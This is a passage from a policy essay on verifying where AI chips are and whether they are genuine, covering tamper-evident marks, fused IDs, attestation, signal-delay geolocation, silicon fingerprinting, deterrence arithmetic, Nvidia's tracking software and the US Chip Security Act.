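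These pictures show large features such as memory arrays and input and output circuits, but not individual logic gates, which are too small for infrared light to resolve. An inspector could compare them with pictures of a genuine H100 and should be able to recognise an older processor with a new engraving, as in the remarked graphics cards. A dead H100 would look the same as a working one. Some malicious changes would also be invisible, because an attacker can alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors without changing the pattern of the metal. Huang tested the method on phone chips and an older processor, not on AI chips.

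The layout is mainly the chip designer's secret. A company that bought its chips from Nvidia has little reason of its own to object to infrared imaging, but one that uses processors it designed itself might refuse. For routine inspections, the known workload is more useful because it exposes most decoys without the inspector having to remove the cooler. Infrared imaging is better suited to chips that will not start, such as when an inspector wants to check whether a chip declared as a failed H100 is actually an H100.

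### Chips that nobody registered

An owner could show inspectors 10,000 genuine, working, correctly marked chips while running another 2,000 unregistered ones in a building the inspectors don't know about.

Treaty proposals aim to close this gap by monitoring production. The few factories that make the processor dies and high-bandwidth memory would report what they receive and ship, as would the plants that package and test the chips. The verifier would check that the totals agree. For example, if a packaging plant received 100,000 good dies, shipped 96,000 finished chips and reported 3,000 spoiled, 1,000 dies would be missing.

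Memory deliveries provide a second check on the chip count. If each chip uses eight memory stacks, the 96,000 finished chips contain 768,000 stacks. Suppose the memory makers delivered 790,000 stacks and the plant reported 14,000 spoiled. The 8,000 missing stacks would be enough for exactly 1,000 chips, which suggests that someone completed those chips and left them out of the records.

A dishonest plant could balance these books by reporting 1,000 more dies and 8,000 more stacks as scrap. Monitors therefore have to count the scrap and watch it being destroyed. They also need to check that the plant is not sending supposedly spoiled parts to another packager.

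The verifier can next compare the finished chips with the registry, number by number. If the plant shipped 96,000 and owners have registered 95,200, investigators have a list of 800 numbers to trace through the sales records. The cryptographic fingerprint that Cankaya wants TSMC to publish would keep anyone from quietly deleting those 800 entries later.

Monitoring cannot account for chips from a factory that refuses to take part. Chips bought before the scheme began are also hard to account for, since they may have been resold over the years. Manufacturers could supply past sales records, but people who bought smuggled chips are unlikely to register them.

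### Insiders and impostors

A corrupt insider can make the first record false. If a factory employee photographs the glitter patch on a dead module and files the picture under a working chip's number, the dead module will pass every later comparison and someone can take the working chip unnoticed. A corrupt inspector can report a match without looking, so no decoy is needed.

A better mark on the servers would not have fixed the problem alleged at Super Micro, which involves people inside the manufacturer. Writers on chip registries often expect the manufacturer to supply the trustworthy records. Super Micro's compliance staff seem to have noticed that something was wrong, but prosecutors say executives with an interest in the sales then worked to undo what the staff had done.

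One precaution is to require two people for each important step. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose this for AI companies that need protection from the most capable states. Nobody would enter the most sensitive areas alone, and critical operations involving the most powerful models would need two authorisations. A chip registry could similarly require two people from different organisations to enrol each chip, and someone outside the sales department to approve the release of any shipment on hold. The SL5 draft also calls for tests to detect counterfeit or altered hardware parts.

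The verifier should assign inspectors to each inspection in random pairs, and as late as possible, because an owner who learns the names a month ahead can try to bribe or threaten both. If ten of 200 inspectors are corrupt, a single inspector picked at random has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, but the chance that both members of a random pair are corrupt is only about 1 in 440.

A second team could also repeat some inspections, using the same list of chips. If it repeated 5 per cent of visits at random, it would have about a 64 per cent chance of checking at least one report from an inspector who had falsified 20. The second visit has to follow quickly, before the owner can bring back the missing hardware.

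Impostors are easier to deal with. The credential check that Avellar and Grunewald recommend helps, but the company being inspected writes the list of names, so it can add an impostor and supply matching papers. Inspectors should also call the law firm on a number they found themselves.

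## Digital identifiers and how they fail

The dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly had the right stickers, but a non-working replica cannot respond to an electronic request. A verifier can use such a request to read a number that the factory fused into the die, have the chip prove that it holds a secret key, or measure small, random manufacturing differences between chips.

| Digital identifier | What it needs that a photograph does not | What it gives that a photograph does not |
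|---|---|---|
| Number fused into the die | Power, working test pins and honest wiring | The number of the die itself, usually without removing the cooler |
| Secret key | Power, a working interface, trustworthy firmware and a trustworthy maker | Remote checks that take seconds and cost very little to repeat |
| Measured differences in the silicon | Power, a working chip and measurements recorded before sale | Remote checks with no stored key to steal |

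A chip needs power to report its digital identifier, so a failed module, a spare on a shelf or a server still in its box cannot report one. An inspector can still photograph a physical mark on any of them.

### The number in the fuses

The fused number is the electronic chip ID, or ECID, which records which wafer the die came from and its position on that wafer. Cankaya traces it to an industry standard from 2013. The factory writes the ECID while testing the wafer, by blowing some of the tiny fuses in a row. An intact fuse might stand for 0 and a blown one for 1. An inspector can read the fuses by connecting an adapter to the chip's four or five test pins.

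The number is hard to change because an electric current can blow a fuse but cannot mend one. Someone with electrical access can therefore spoil the number but usually can't change it to a number of their choice. Suppose two chips have random 64-bit numbers. Blowing more fuses can turn the first number into the second only if the second has a 1 everywhere the first does. The chance of that is (3/4)^64, or about 1 in 100 million.

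ECIDs are not random, and those of two dies from one wafer may differ by only a few bits. If the ID stores the die's column in plain binary, column 5 is 0101 and column 7 is 0111, so blowing one fuse would turn the first into the second. A maker can prevent this by also storing, in fuses, the number of intact fuses in the ID. Blowing another fuse in the ID would then lower the true count, while blowing fuses in the stored count could only raise it, so the two would never match.

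To rebuild a blown fuse, an attacker would have to remove the chip's package, edit the metal with a focused ion beam and repackage the chip. Cankaya expects that laboratories can detect this from surface damage, poor bonds or traces of acid, but found no published work showing that acid traces reveal this kind of tampering.

A cheater can more easily fake the ECID without touching the fuses. Like an engraved number, an ECID identifies a chip but does not authenticate it, because it is the same every time. Anyone who has read it once can program a cheap microcontroller to send it. If the owner wires this device to a decoy's test pins, the inspector's adapter will receive the registered number.

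The ECID is still useful against less determined cheats, and a customs officer can check it against a list of stolen chips. Cankaya also describes a 2019 proposal by Zhang and Guin in which every company that handles a chip digitally signs its ECID when passing it on. This would make the paperwork much harder to forge, but the signatures would not prove that the chip in the crate is the one the ECID was assigned to.

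### Keys and signatures

Attestation prevents replay by requiring a different response each time. It works in five steps:

1. At the factory, the chip receives a secret key or generates one itself. The maker issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The verifier sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip combines the challenge with a description of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and signs the result with the secret key.
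4. The verifier checks the signature with the public key, and checks the maker's records to confirm that the certificate is genuine and still valid.
5. The verifier compares the description of the firmware with the maker's list of approved versions.

A textbook signature scheme called RSA shows how someone can check a signature without knowing the secret. In a toy version, the public key is the pair of numbers 3 and 33, and the secret key is 7. To sign the challenge 4, the chip raises it to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

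4^7 = 16,384 = (496 × 33) + 16

The signature is 16. The verifier raises it to the 3rd power and again keeps the remainder:

16^3 = 4,096 = (124 × 33) + 4

The result matches the challenge, so the signature is valid. If the next challenge is 5, the old signature won't match it. Anyone can work out the secret from a number as small as 33, but real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

A valid signature proves that some device with the secret key has just responded. The chip's report of which firmware it is running is less certain, because the chip itself produces it. If someone has altered the circuits or the first piece of firmware to run, the chip may report an approved version while running another. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that maliciously modified hardware can bypass software and cryptographic protections, and has looked at using physical measurements to detect such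 hardware.

The verifier also has to trust the maker, which could keep copies of the keys or issue certificates for chips that do not exist. A chip that generates its own key reduces the risk of copied keys, but outsiders still have to believe that the maker built it that way. A US regulator may be content to rely on Nvidia's records, but China would have much less reason to accept them under a treaty.

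With digital identifiers, a verifier can check every chip in a registry as often as it likes. The CNAS plan for a million exported chips involved about 460 inspections a year, so each chip would be inspected about once every 2,200 years on average. Those inspections would be enough to show whether many chips were missing, but a daily electronic check would also show which ones had stopped responding.

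### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip in Shenzhen can sign a challenge and send the reply through a computer in Malaysia. The signature will be valid, so the verifier needs separate evidence of where the chip is. It can get this by timing the reply, because no signal travels faster than light. If the reply arrives after time t, the chip's distance d from the verifier's server is at most

d = ct / 2

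where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Dividing by 2 allows for the journey there and back.

In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location in Singapore sends the chip a challenge. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A reply from China's southern island province of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 13 milliseconds.

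Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre than in a vacuum, so a chip connected by fibre has to be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server to reply in 10 milliseconds. It usually has to be closer, because cables rarely run straight. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many landmark servers near countries with a high risk of diversion and keeping a registry of where each chip should be. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne, concludes that locating chips by reply time is much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls.

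An owner can delay a reply by sending it on a detour, which makes the chip seem farther away. This hides the chip's true location but does not help it pass the location check. Ordinary network congestion also delays replies, so a late reply is only a reason to investigate.

Avellar and Grunewald also warn that an owner could use private fibre to make a chip seem closer than it is if the verifier assumes ordinary internet speeds instead of the speed of light. The verifier might take a 20-millisecond reply to mean that the chip is about 1,000 kilometres away, but a direct fibre line can carry a signal 2,000 kilometres and back in that time. Someone who gains control of a landmark server can report false times.

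Delay checks start only when someone installs the chip and connects it to a network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the checks would therefore miss any diversion in transit or in a warehouse. In the Super Micro case, the servers were supposedly still in boxes, so nobody would have expected their chips to respond. Requiring every chip to report within, say, 60 days of export would narrow this gap, but smugglers would still have a two-month head start.

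The firmware and landmark servers would cost little. Brass and Aarne, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million exported chips, the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year. By contrast, CNAS's plan for returning chips by post would cost nearly $1,400 per inspection, even at 9,300 inspections a year.

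Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, compared delay checks with other ways of locating chips. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, described the results to Tavenner for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). The team judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only delay checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks. Feldgoise still sees serious limitations in delay checks and would keep inspections for following up on suspicious results.

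CSET found that sending chips in by post was not secure enough, whereas Avellar and Grunewald rated it highly effective. How well it works depends largely on whether embassy staff would recognise a forgery, which nobody appears to have tested.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already has software that does some of this. NVIDIA (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence as a service that lets data-centre operators monitor the temperature, power use and health of their processors. A small program on each server sends the measurements to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. Nvidia has published the program's source code so that customers can examine it. The service became generally available in May 2026.

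According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), which summarises a report in The Register, the software signs its data, including network delays, using a certificate that Nvidia builds into each data-centre processor. A signed delay measurement is worth little if the owner's computer did the timing, so the server at the other end should time the reply. An Nvidia official quoted by The American Bazaar said that delays to Nvidia's servers would locate a chip about as well as other internet services can. That may be enough to identify the country if the owner is honest, but it is much weaker than a distance limit based on the speed of light.

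On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software at some overseas "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 processors and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The 100,000 processors are equivalent to about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips.

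Older chips get less protection. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the software runs on three generations of Nvidia chips but provides attestation only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which leaves out the H100 and H200. Avellar and Grunewald report that an early version of the delay check has worked on H100s, so the hardware itself is not the obstacle. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or exactly how audits will establish location.

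It is also unclear how much the software will help find smuggled chips. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch's report that Fleet Intelligence does not provide data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled stock by itself. A smuggler has no reason to install the software. Someone can notice a missing chip only if they have a list of the chips that should be reporting and investigate those that are not.

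In a case that came to light the same day, the server maker Gigabyte said that Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. If Gigabyte had registered the chips and someone had been checking for daily reports from Malaysia, missing reports might have raised an alarm within weeks.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking is not feasible at scale, and that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. The first objection looks weaker now that Nvidia is making tracking a condition of some sales. The second is correct, but it applies equally to physical inspection. A customer in China may be using a chip in Singapore, a problem that a separate US rule on remote access, in effect since November 2026, is meant to address.

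### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unfeasible. Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, has since said Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account.

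The bill is close to becoming law. Congressional leaders plan to include it in the annual defence bill, and the last senator whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the text had changed very little. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. As of November, the Trump administration had not endorsed the chip measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

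The Chip Security Act would allow a physical method instead of a digital one. The March committee text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows software, firmware, hardware or "a physical security mechanism", and lists periodic on-site audits and inventories as one option. The Commerce Department would choose among the options and have a year to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original version. It would also have to write a rule for reporting chips whose location can't be confirmed, including cases of suspected tampering.

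Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or come at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. The Commerce Department could fix this in its rules. Rehman also notes that the bill allows the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user but does not require it to. This gap is more serious because every kind of check depends on that record.

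The bill includes no way to disable a diverted chip, so finding one would not stop it from working. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced processors to verify a licence before connecting.

### When someone copies a key

Attestation depends on keeping the key secret from the person who has the chip. Nvidia's Confidential Compute system provides the attestation, but Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia did not design it to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access. Such an attacker may be able to extract the key with specialised laboratory equipment.

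A device with a copy of a chip's key can answer in the chip's place. The owner could leave a small computer holding the key in the declared data centre and ship the AI chip elsewhere. The computer would sign each new challenge correctly, and its replies would arrive on time because it is in the right building. It could hold the keys of thousands of chips and answer for an entire data centre. Remote checks would not reveal the substitution, though an inspector who visited would notice that the chips were missing.

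To be useful to a smuggler, an attack must leave the chip working and cost less than the profit from diverting it. Suppose an attack costs $10 million to develop and almost nothing to repeat. That is far too much for one chip, but spread over 10,000 chips it comes to $1,000 each. The development cost would deter a small reseller more than a state, as would the cost of machines for copying glitter patterns.

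Running a known workload exposes most decoys when an inspector does it on site, but it works less well remotely. The small computer could pass the work to the real chip abroad and return the answer. In a test lasting several minutes, the extra network delay of a fraction of a second would be hard to notice. The test would show that a suitable chip was working somewhere, but not that it was in the declared building.

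The maker can revoke a chip's certificate once it learns that someone has copied the key. But copying can be hard to detect, because a device with the copied key produces the same valid signatures as the original chip, and the owner can keep the original off the network so that the two never respond at the same time.

### Recognising a chip by its behaviour

Manufacturing never produces two identical chips. Small variations in the silicon make some circuits slightly faster than others, and software can measure the resulting pattern. Like a glitter pattern, it arises by chance, and nobody has to store it as a key.

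*DRAWNAPART* (2022) used this effect to tell apart graphics processors of the same model through an ordinary web page. A processor draws many points at once by splitting the work among its execution units, the parts that do the calculations. The web page gives one unit a slow task and the others a trivial one, so the total time depends mainly on the slow unit. Repeating this for different points builds a profile of which units are faster.

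Tee and Happel applied a related idea to AI chips. Their program makes the many processors inside a GPU race to read a shared counter and increase it by one. The numbers each processor reads depend on the order in which the processors reach the counter, which differs between chips. A starting number called a seed determines how long each processor waits before each round. Different seeds produce different fingerprints, so an owner cannot record one response and use it for every later challenge.

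The researchers rented 24 Nvidia H200s through the cloud provider vast.ai and ran the fingerprinting program on each chip ten times with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the enrolment record and compared the other two with the records of all 24 chips. The closest record belonged to the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100 per cent. In a separate test on eight chips, 16 different seeds gave clearly distinct fingerprints.

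With so few chips, the true accuracy could be as low as 98.5 per cent even for paired runs. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, that would mean about 150 errors. The test was also easier than catching an impostor, in that each fingerprint had to match one of 24 known chips. A chip from outside the group would also have had a closest match, so to reject it a verifier needs a limit on how different two readings may be. Tee and Happel found that readings from the same chip occasionally differed a lot, so a strict limit would reject some genuine chips.

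They also did not test whether the fingerprints survive months of use, transport, changes in temperature or switching the power off and on. *A methodology to identify identical single-board computers based on hardware behavior fingerprinting* (2021) tested several fingerprinting methods on small, cheap computers. One method, which timed various graphics operations, recognised each computer only until it restarted. Two others, which timed short functions, did not work at all. The paper's own method identified every computer, but it fixed the processor's clock speed and reserved parts of the processor for the measurement. An operator might not accept these conditions on a busy AI server.

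Enrolment takes time too. Each run lasts about 2.9 seconds, so recording eight runs for one seed takes about 23 seconds. A verifier that wanted a fresh seed every day for three years would need about 1,100 seeds, which would take about seven hours to record on each chip before sale. Recording enough seeds for weekly checks would take about an hour.

The length of a run also makes the chip harder to locate. If the running time varied by 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel an extra 2,900 kilometres each way through optical fibre. Tee and Happel warn that an owner could also gain time for the signal to travel farther by running the chip faster than normal or improving the program.

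The method fails completely if someone can predict a chip's fingerprint without having the chip, for example by building an accurate enough simulation. Tee and Happel have not ruled this out and call for repeated attempts to break the system. They also suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an attacker who can imitate the known ones still risks facing a new one. But the verifier can only check a chip's response to a program against a genuine response recorded earlier, so it would have to write the extra programs before the chips are sold, run them at the factory and keep them secret.

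## When a physical mark is enough

Someone with enough time and money can beat any of the marks, seals and digital identifiers described so far. A check can still be worth having if it makes cheating a bad bet. Cankaya takes a simple test for this from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied opponents that cheat only if they can stay hidden. A check deters an owner of this kind when

p × L > G

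where p is the chance of being caught, L is what the owner would lose if caught, and G is what it would gain by cheating.

Suppose, for illustration, that an owner could make $10 million by selling chips to a banned buyer, but would lose $100 million in fines and business if caught. The chance of being caught has to be above 10 per cent for cheating to be unprofitable. At 12 per cent, the expected loss is $12 million, which is more than the owner would make. At 8 per cent, it is only $8 million, so cheating is still profitable.

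A 10 per cent chance of catching the owner takes far fewer inspections than a 95 per cent chance. Suppose the owner makes the $10 million by selling 1,000 of its 10,000 chips at a profit of $10,000 each and replacing them with forgeries. If inspectors notice one in ten of the forgeries they examine, checking 11 chips chosen at random gives them about a 10.5 per cent chance of catching the owner. They would have to check 299 for a 95 per cent chance. Selling fewer chips wouldn't help the owner if the penalty and the number of inspections stayed the same. With 100 forgeries, the owner would gain $1 million but face a 1.1 per cent chance of being caught, for an expected penalty of $1.1 million.

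The test fails when the owner values the gain more than any penalty. If a government thought a secret AI project was worth $200 million and expected to lose only $100 million if caught, even certain detection would not deter it, unless detection also stopped the project. Inspections would then mainly serve to warn other countries.

Detection also has to lead to a penalty. If inspectors find half of all frauds but owners explain away nine in ten of those, the chance that a fraud is penalised is only 5 per cent. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens when a cheater can pass off anomalies as malfunctions, but also that a verifier who treats every fault as a deliberate violation will soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of escalating on ambiguous evidence, and proposes that both sides agree in advance on a series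 of investigations, each more revealing than the last, that always ends by attributing the anomaly to either error or malice.

Verifiers also have little power to punish some owners. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) discusses a US policy of allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Some researchers estimated that Chinese buyers could purchase just under a million of the chips under that policy. The report predicts that the policy's conditions will depend on how credibly the United States can audit and enforce them inside China, where it has little leverage. A glitter mark might show that one of those chips had moved, but Washington could do little to penalize the owner except refuse further sales.

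### Five settings

How much a mark has to withstand depends on who holds the chips, whether anyone can switch them on and who is watching them. The table shows whether each method is enough on its own. The entries are judgements, because nobody has compared these methods side by side on AI chips.

| Setting | Number | Random pattern | Seal | Digital identifier | Best pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
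| Storage or transit | Only for sorting | For identity, against smugglers | For short trips | No, because the chips have no power | Pattern on the module, seal on the crate or storeroom |
| Older chips without secure keys | No | For identity, but not for whether the chip works | No | No, because a cheap device can imitate the fused number | Pattern and a known workload |
| Routine export checks on companies | As a first screen | Probably, but slow to read | No | Mostly, once the chips are installed | Serial number and attestation |
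| Treaty between rivals, guarded sites | For counting | For spot checks | As one layer | No, because neither side trusts the other's chips | Guards and patterns |
| Treaty between rivals, no guards | No | No | No | No | Patterns and attestation, though a capable state could still beat them |

Physical marks have the clearest advantage when chips are switched off, which a treaty might require, for instance during a crisis. Scher and Thiergart point out that AI chips need racks, cooling and network equipment to operate, so an inspector who sees them stacked on a table knows they are idle. Inspectors could test a sample, photograph the marks, lock the chips in a storeroom and seal the door. One door can protect thousands of chips, so inspectors would have few seals to check and could afford a camera for each. Against a state, the storeroom would also need a guard, since a practised attacker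 can defeat most seals in a minute or two.

Older chips are harder to verify because they are already in use. Some, including the H100, hold a secret key. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute describes Nvidia's key as very small, directly on the die and difficult to remove. A well-equipped state may still be able to extract it. If a chip has no key or its key is in doubt, inspectors can use a random pattern to confirm that the module is the registered one, and run a known workload to check that the chips on it still work.

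The notes to a draft treaty on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies conclude that current chips are so poorly secured that the only feasible alternative to destroying them is to gather them in monitored sites. The rule would cover any cluster of more than 16 H100s (16 of them cost about $500,000 in total in mid-2025). Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Marks would be useful during the move, because inspectors could photograph each module before it left a small site and check it on arrival. According to the notes, secure remote monitoring would take an estimated two to five years to develop, plus one or two more to retrofit chips that inspectors are already tracking.

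The deterrence test is easiest to pass in routine export checks, because a company that loses its supply of chips may lose its whole business. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and using attestation as confirmation. The two methods cover different stages of a chip's life, since inspectors can read labels in a warehouse but need a working chip for attestation. They also see export controls as a chance to try out methods that a later treaty might need.

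*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs and check compliance by tracking chips and verifying their use. Marks matter less if the sites have guards. In Cankaya's design, guards and sensors continuously watch the perimeter, everyone who goes in or out, and the devices they touch inside. Inspectors check only a random sample of any seals. Scher and Thiergart suggest that both sides jointly watch the doors equipment passes through, and cite the START treaty as a precedent. An owner who is never alone with the hardware has no opportunity to swap it, so a plain number is nearly enough for keeping count. Random patterns would still help if a camera failed or someone bribed a guard.

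Without guards, a state has years to study the marks, practise on replicas and desolder packages in private. Combining several methods would raise its costs, but probably not by the factor of 100 that Scher and Thiergart want. Cankaya doubts that anyone will find a way soon, if ever, to fully protect unguarded hardware against a state. A treaty without guards would have to rely heavily on evidence from outside the data centre, such as whistleblower reports and intelligence.

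### Is low technology enough already?

Much of the disagreement about low-technology verification is about how much access governments would allow. Scher and Thiergart propose a registry and inspections, which rely on access in place of technology that doesn't exist yet. They assume worldwide political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They have little faith in the cheapest mark, writing that "Basic serial numbers are not adversarially robust". They would prefer to identify each chip by a secret key or a physical unclonable function, the category that includes glitter patterns.

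*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, August 2026) makes the most optimistic case, arguing that governments could verify a slowdown in AI development without inventing anything. It proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could examine the hardware, question employees and read the companies' messages, code and records of computer use. Most of the monitoring systems already exist, because many companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes, and AI agents could help inspectors search the data.

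The argument is persuasive for companies that inspectors can enter, because it would be difficult to hide a large training run from people who can read the work logs. But this "low technology" approach requires people to see almost everything, which is much more than reading a mark. The plan also depends on companies having no hidden sites. To check for these, the article proposes comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the chips that companies declare, and using satellite images and electricity data as a further precaution. These checks could show how many chips are missing, but they wouldn't necessarily find them.

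If either country refused access, the article suggests slowing that country's AI development through export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks. These measures could provoke the kind of conflict that an agreement is meant to prevent.

Cankaya wants as little manual inspection as possible, both to protect secrets and because the system would screen millions of computing jobs a day. Physical guarding is still a prerequisite. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, favour six largely independent layers:

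- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Physical marks are not one of the six layers, though tamper-proof server enclosures are among the supporting technologies that still need work. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the three technical layers until much more research is done. The three layers that rely on people could start sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work.

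The value of extra layers depends on whether they fail independently. If six layers each had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation and failed independently, together they would have an 88 per cent chance. If a single trick could defeat all six, the chance would still be only 30 per cent. If the same bribed inspector checks both a mark and a seal, the two are therefore less valuable than a mark and a whistleblower.

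In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also recommend combining imperfect tools. They judge that states could already verify an agreement to share AI chips, provided the sender could tolerate the risk of misuse. They think states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Physical marks can help verify a sharing agreement by showing whether the chips are where they should be. They help much less with rules about computing, since a correctly marked chip can run a forbidden program.

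### Reading a mark and a key together

Physical marks and digital identifiers have different weaknesses. A visiting inspector can see that a chip is missing even if someone has copied its key, and a dead module with a copied mark can't sign a challenge. To pass both checks, a cheater needs a decoy with a forged mark and a copied key.

The inspector has to check both the pattern and the key on the same module during the same visit. Otherwise the owner could present a marked decoy while the genuine chip signed the challenge from another country. The inspector should unplug the server from the network, photograph the pattern and then send a fresh challenge over a cable they brought. Having the server run a known workload would then rule out the possibility that a small computer with a copied key had answered the challenge. The chip's registry entry has to include its pattern and public key alongside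 its numbers.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using remote location checks to decide where to send inspectors. This is efficient, but an owner with well-made copies of the keys would never produce a suspicious result. So some visits have to be random, including visits to sites where the remote checks look perfect. By the deterrence test, a few random visits may be enough for a company. If 10 per cent of an owner's chips were missing and it had no decoys, a visit that examined two chips would have a 19 per cent chance of exposing it.

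### Equipment that both sides can examine

In July 2025 Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives to discuss location tracking and alleged security risks in its H20 chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the question of whether such built-in controls will damage trust in American technology more widely.

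Electronics that both sides trust may not be achievable soon. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried to build them for three decades but have not managed anything beyond extremely simple circuits. There is no accepted way to prove that an electronic system contains no hidden weakness.

A coating is much easier to agree on. Both sides could buy the resin and flakes, mix them in front of each other and each take a sample home to analyse. Cankaya makes a similar argument about optical splitters, which copy the signal in a glass fibre into two. The simplest kind is strands of glass fused together, and either side can check one under a microscope. If an examination would destroy the part, the two sides can use replaceable parts and send randomly chosen ones to a laboratory. They could check seals and lamps the same way.

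A digital camera is harder to check because it contains chips. Both sides can examine the lens and the housing, but the image sensor and processor raise the same doubts as any other electronics. For computers, Cankaya proposes that each side process the same data on its own machine and compare the results. For a glitter mark, each side could photograph the same patch with its own camera and compare the picture with its own copy of the enrolment record. Neither would have to trust the other's equipment to get the right answer. The owner might still worry about what else the inspector's camera had recorded, so the two sides could agree to leave that camera on site and release only the result. An instant film camera would avoid most of the electronics, though matching the prints would take more work.

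A chip can carry a trustworthy mark and still be untrustworthy itself. Cankaya's system deals with untrusted chips by checking their work on separate computers, but the verifier still needs to know which chips exist. In an online discussion headed *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that the system would at least need chip tracking that both sides trust, because a government could build data centres the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed, but treated the problem as outside the paper's scope and more political than technological. Marks that both sides can examine would help with this tracking, but only for chips that someone has found or declared.

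### Intrusion, secrecy and surveillance

The openness needed to prove compliance can make a state feel less secure. Harack and colleagues call this the central political challenge for some AI agreements, particularly if armies and intelligence agencies use the same kinds of chips as companies. AI Frontiers argues that AI companies' secrets are already easy for states to steal, because employees change jobs, publish research and post breakthroughs on internal message boards, and foreign governments can bribe insiders or break into company networks. Even if that is true of companies, it is a weak reason for a military to let in a rival's inspectors.

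Physical marking requires much less disclosure than Whole-Lab Inspection. A photograph of glitter reveals nothing about an AI model's code or data. But the registry reveals how many chips an owner has and where they are, which would help someone planning sabotage. An inspector who gets close to a server could also plant something in it. The owner's staff could do all the handling while the inspector watched, and Cankaya suggests that the owner could require inspection teams whose members have diverse backgrounds and watch each other. Asking owners to send in selected chips keeps inspectors out of the building, but then they can't see what else is there.

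Critics of chip registration also fear domestic surveillance. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, responds to people who called Plan A, a proposed US–Chinese deal, a "global panopticon". Under the plan, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. The essay compares this to US rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which costs about $14 for a month's supply despite the rules. It acknowledges that those rules cause paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. The essay's guess is that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few per cent and make the chip industry one of the most heavily regulated in the United States, with little effect on ordinary people.

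The comparison with pharmacies works fairly well for a national registry, since there are few chip factories and a single H100 costs about $40,000. It is less reassuring about a treaty, because pharmacies don't have to admit a rival country's inspectors. Plan A would also eventually let either government halt the chips remotely. A coat of lacquer can't halt a chip or send data to anyone, so the objection to marks is mainly to the registry and what governments might do with it.

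The same dispute has arisen over digital location checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, replies that the checks would collect far less data than chip companies already gather about their customers, which includes each processor's power use and temperature. But a customer may be willing to give a supplier information that it would not want to give a government.

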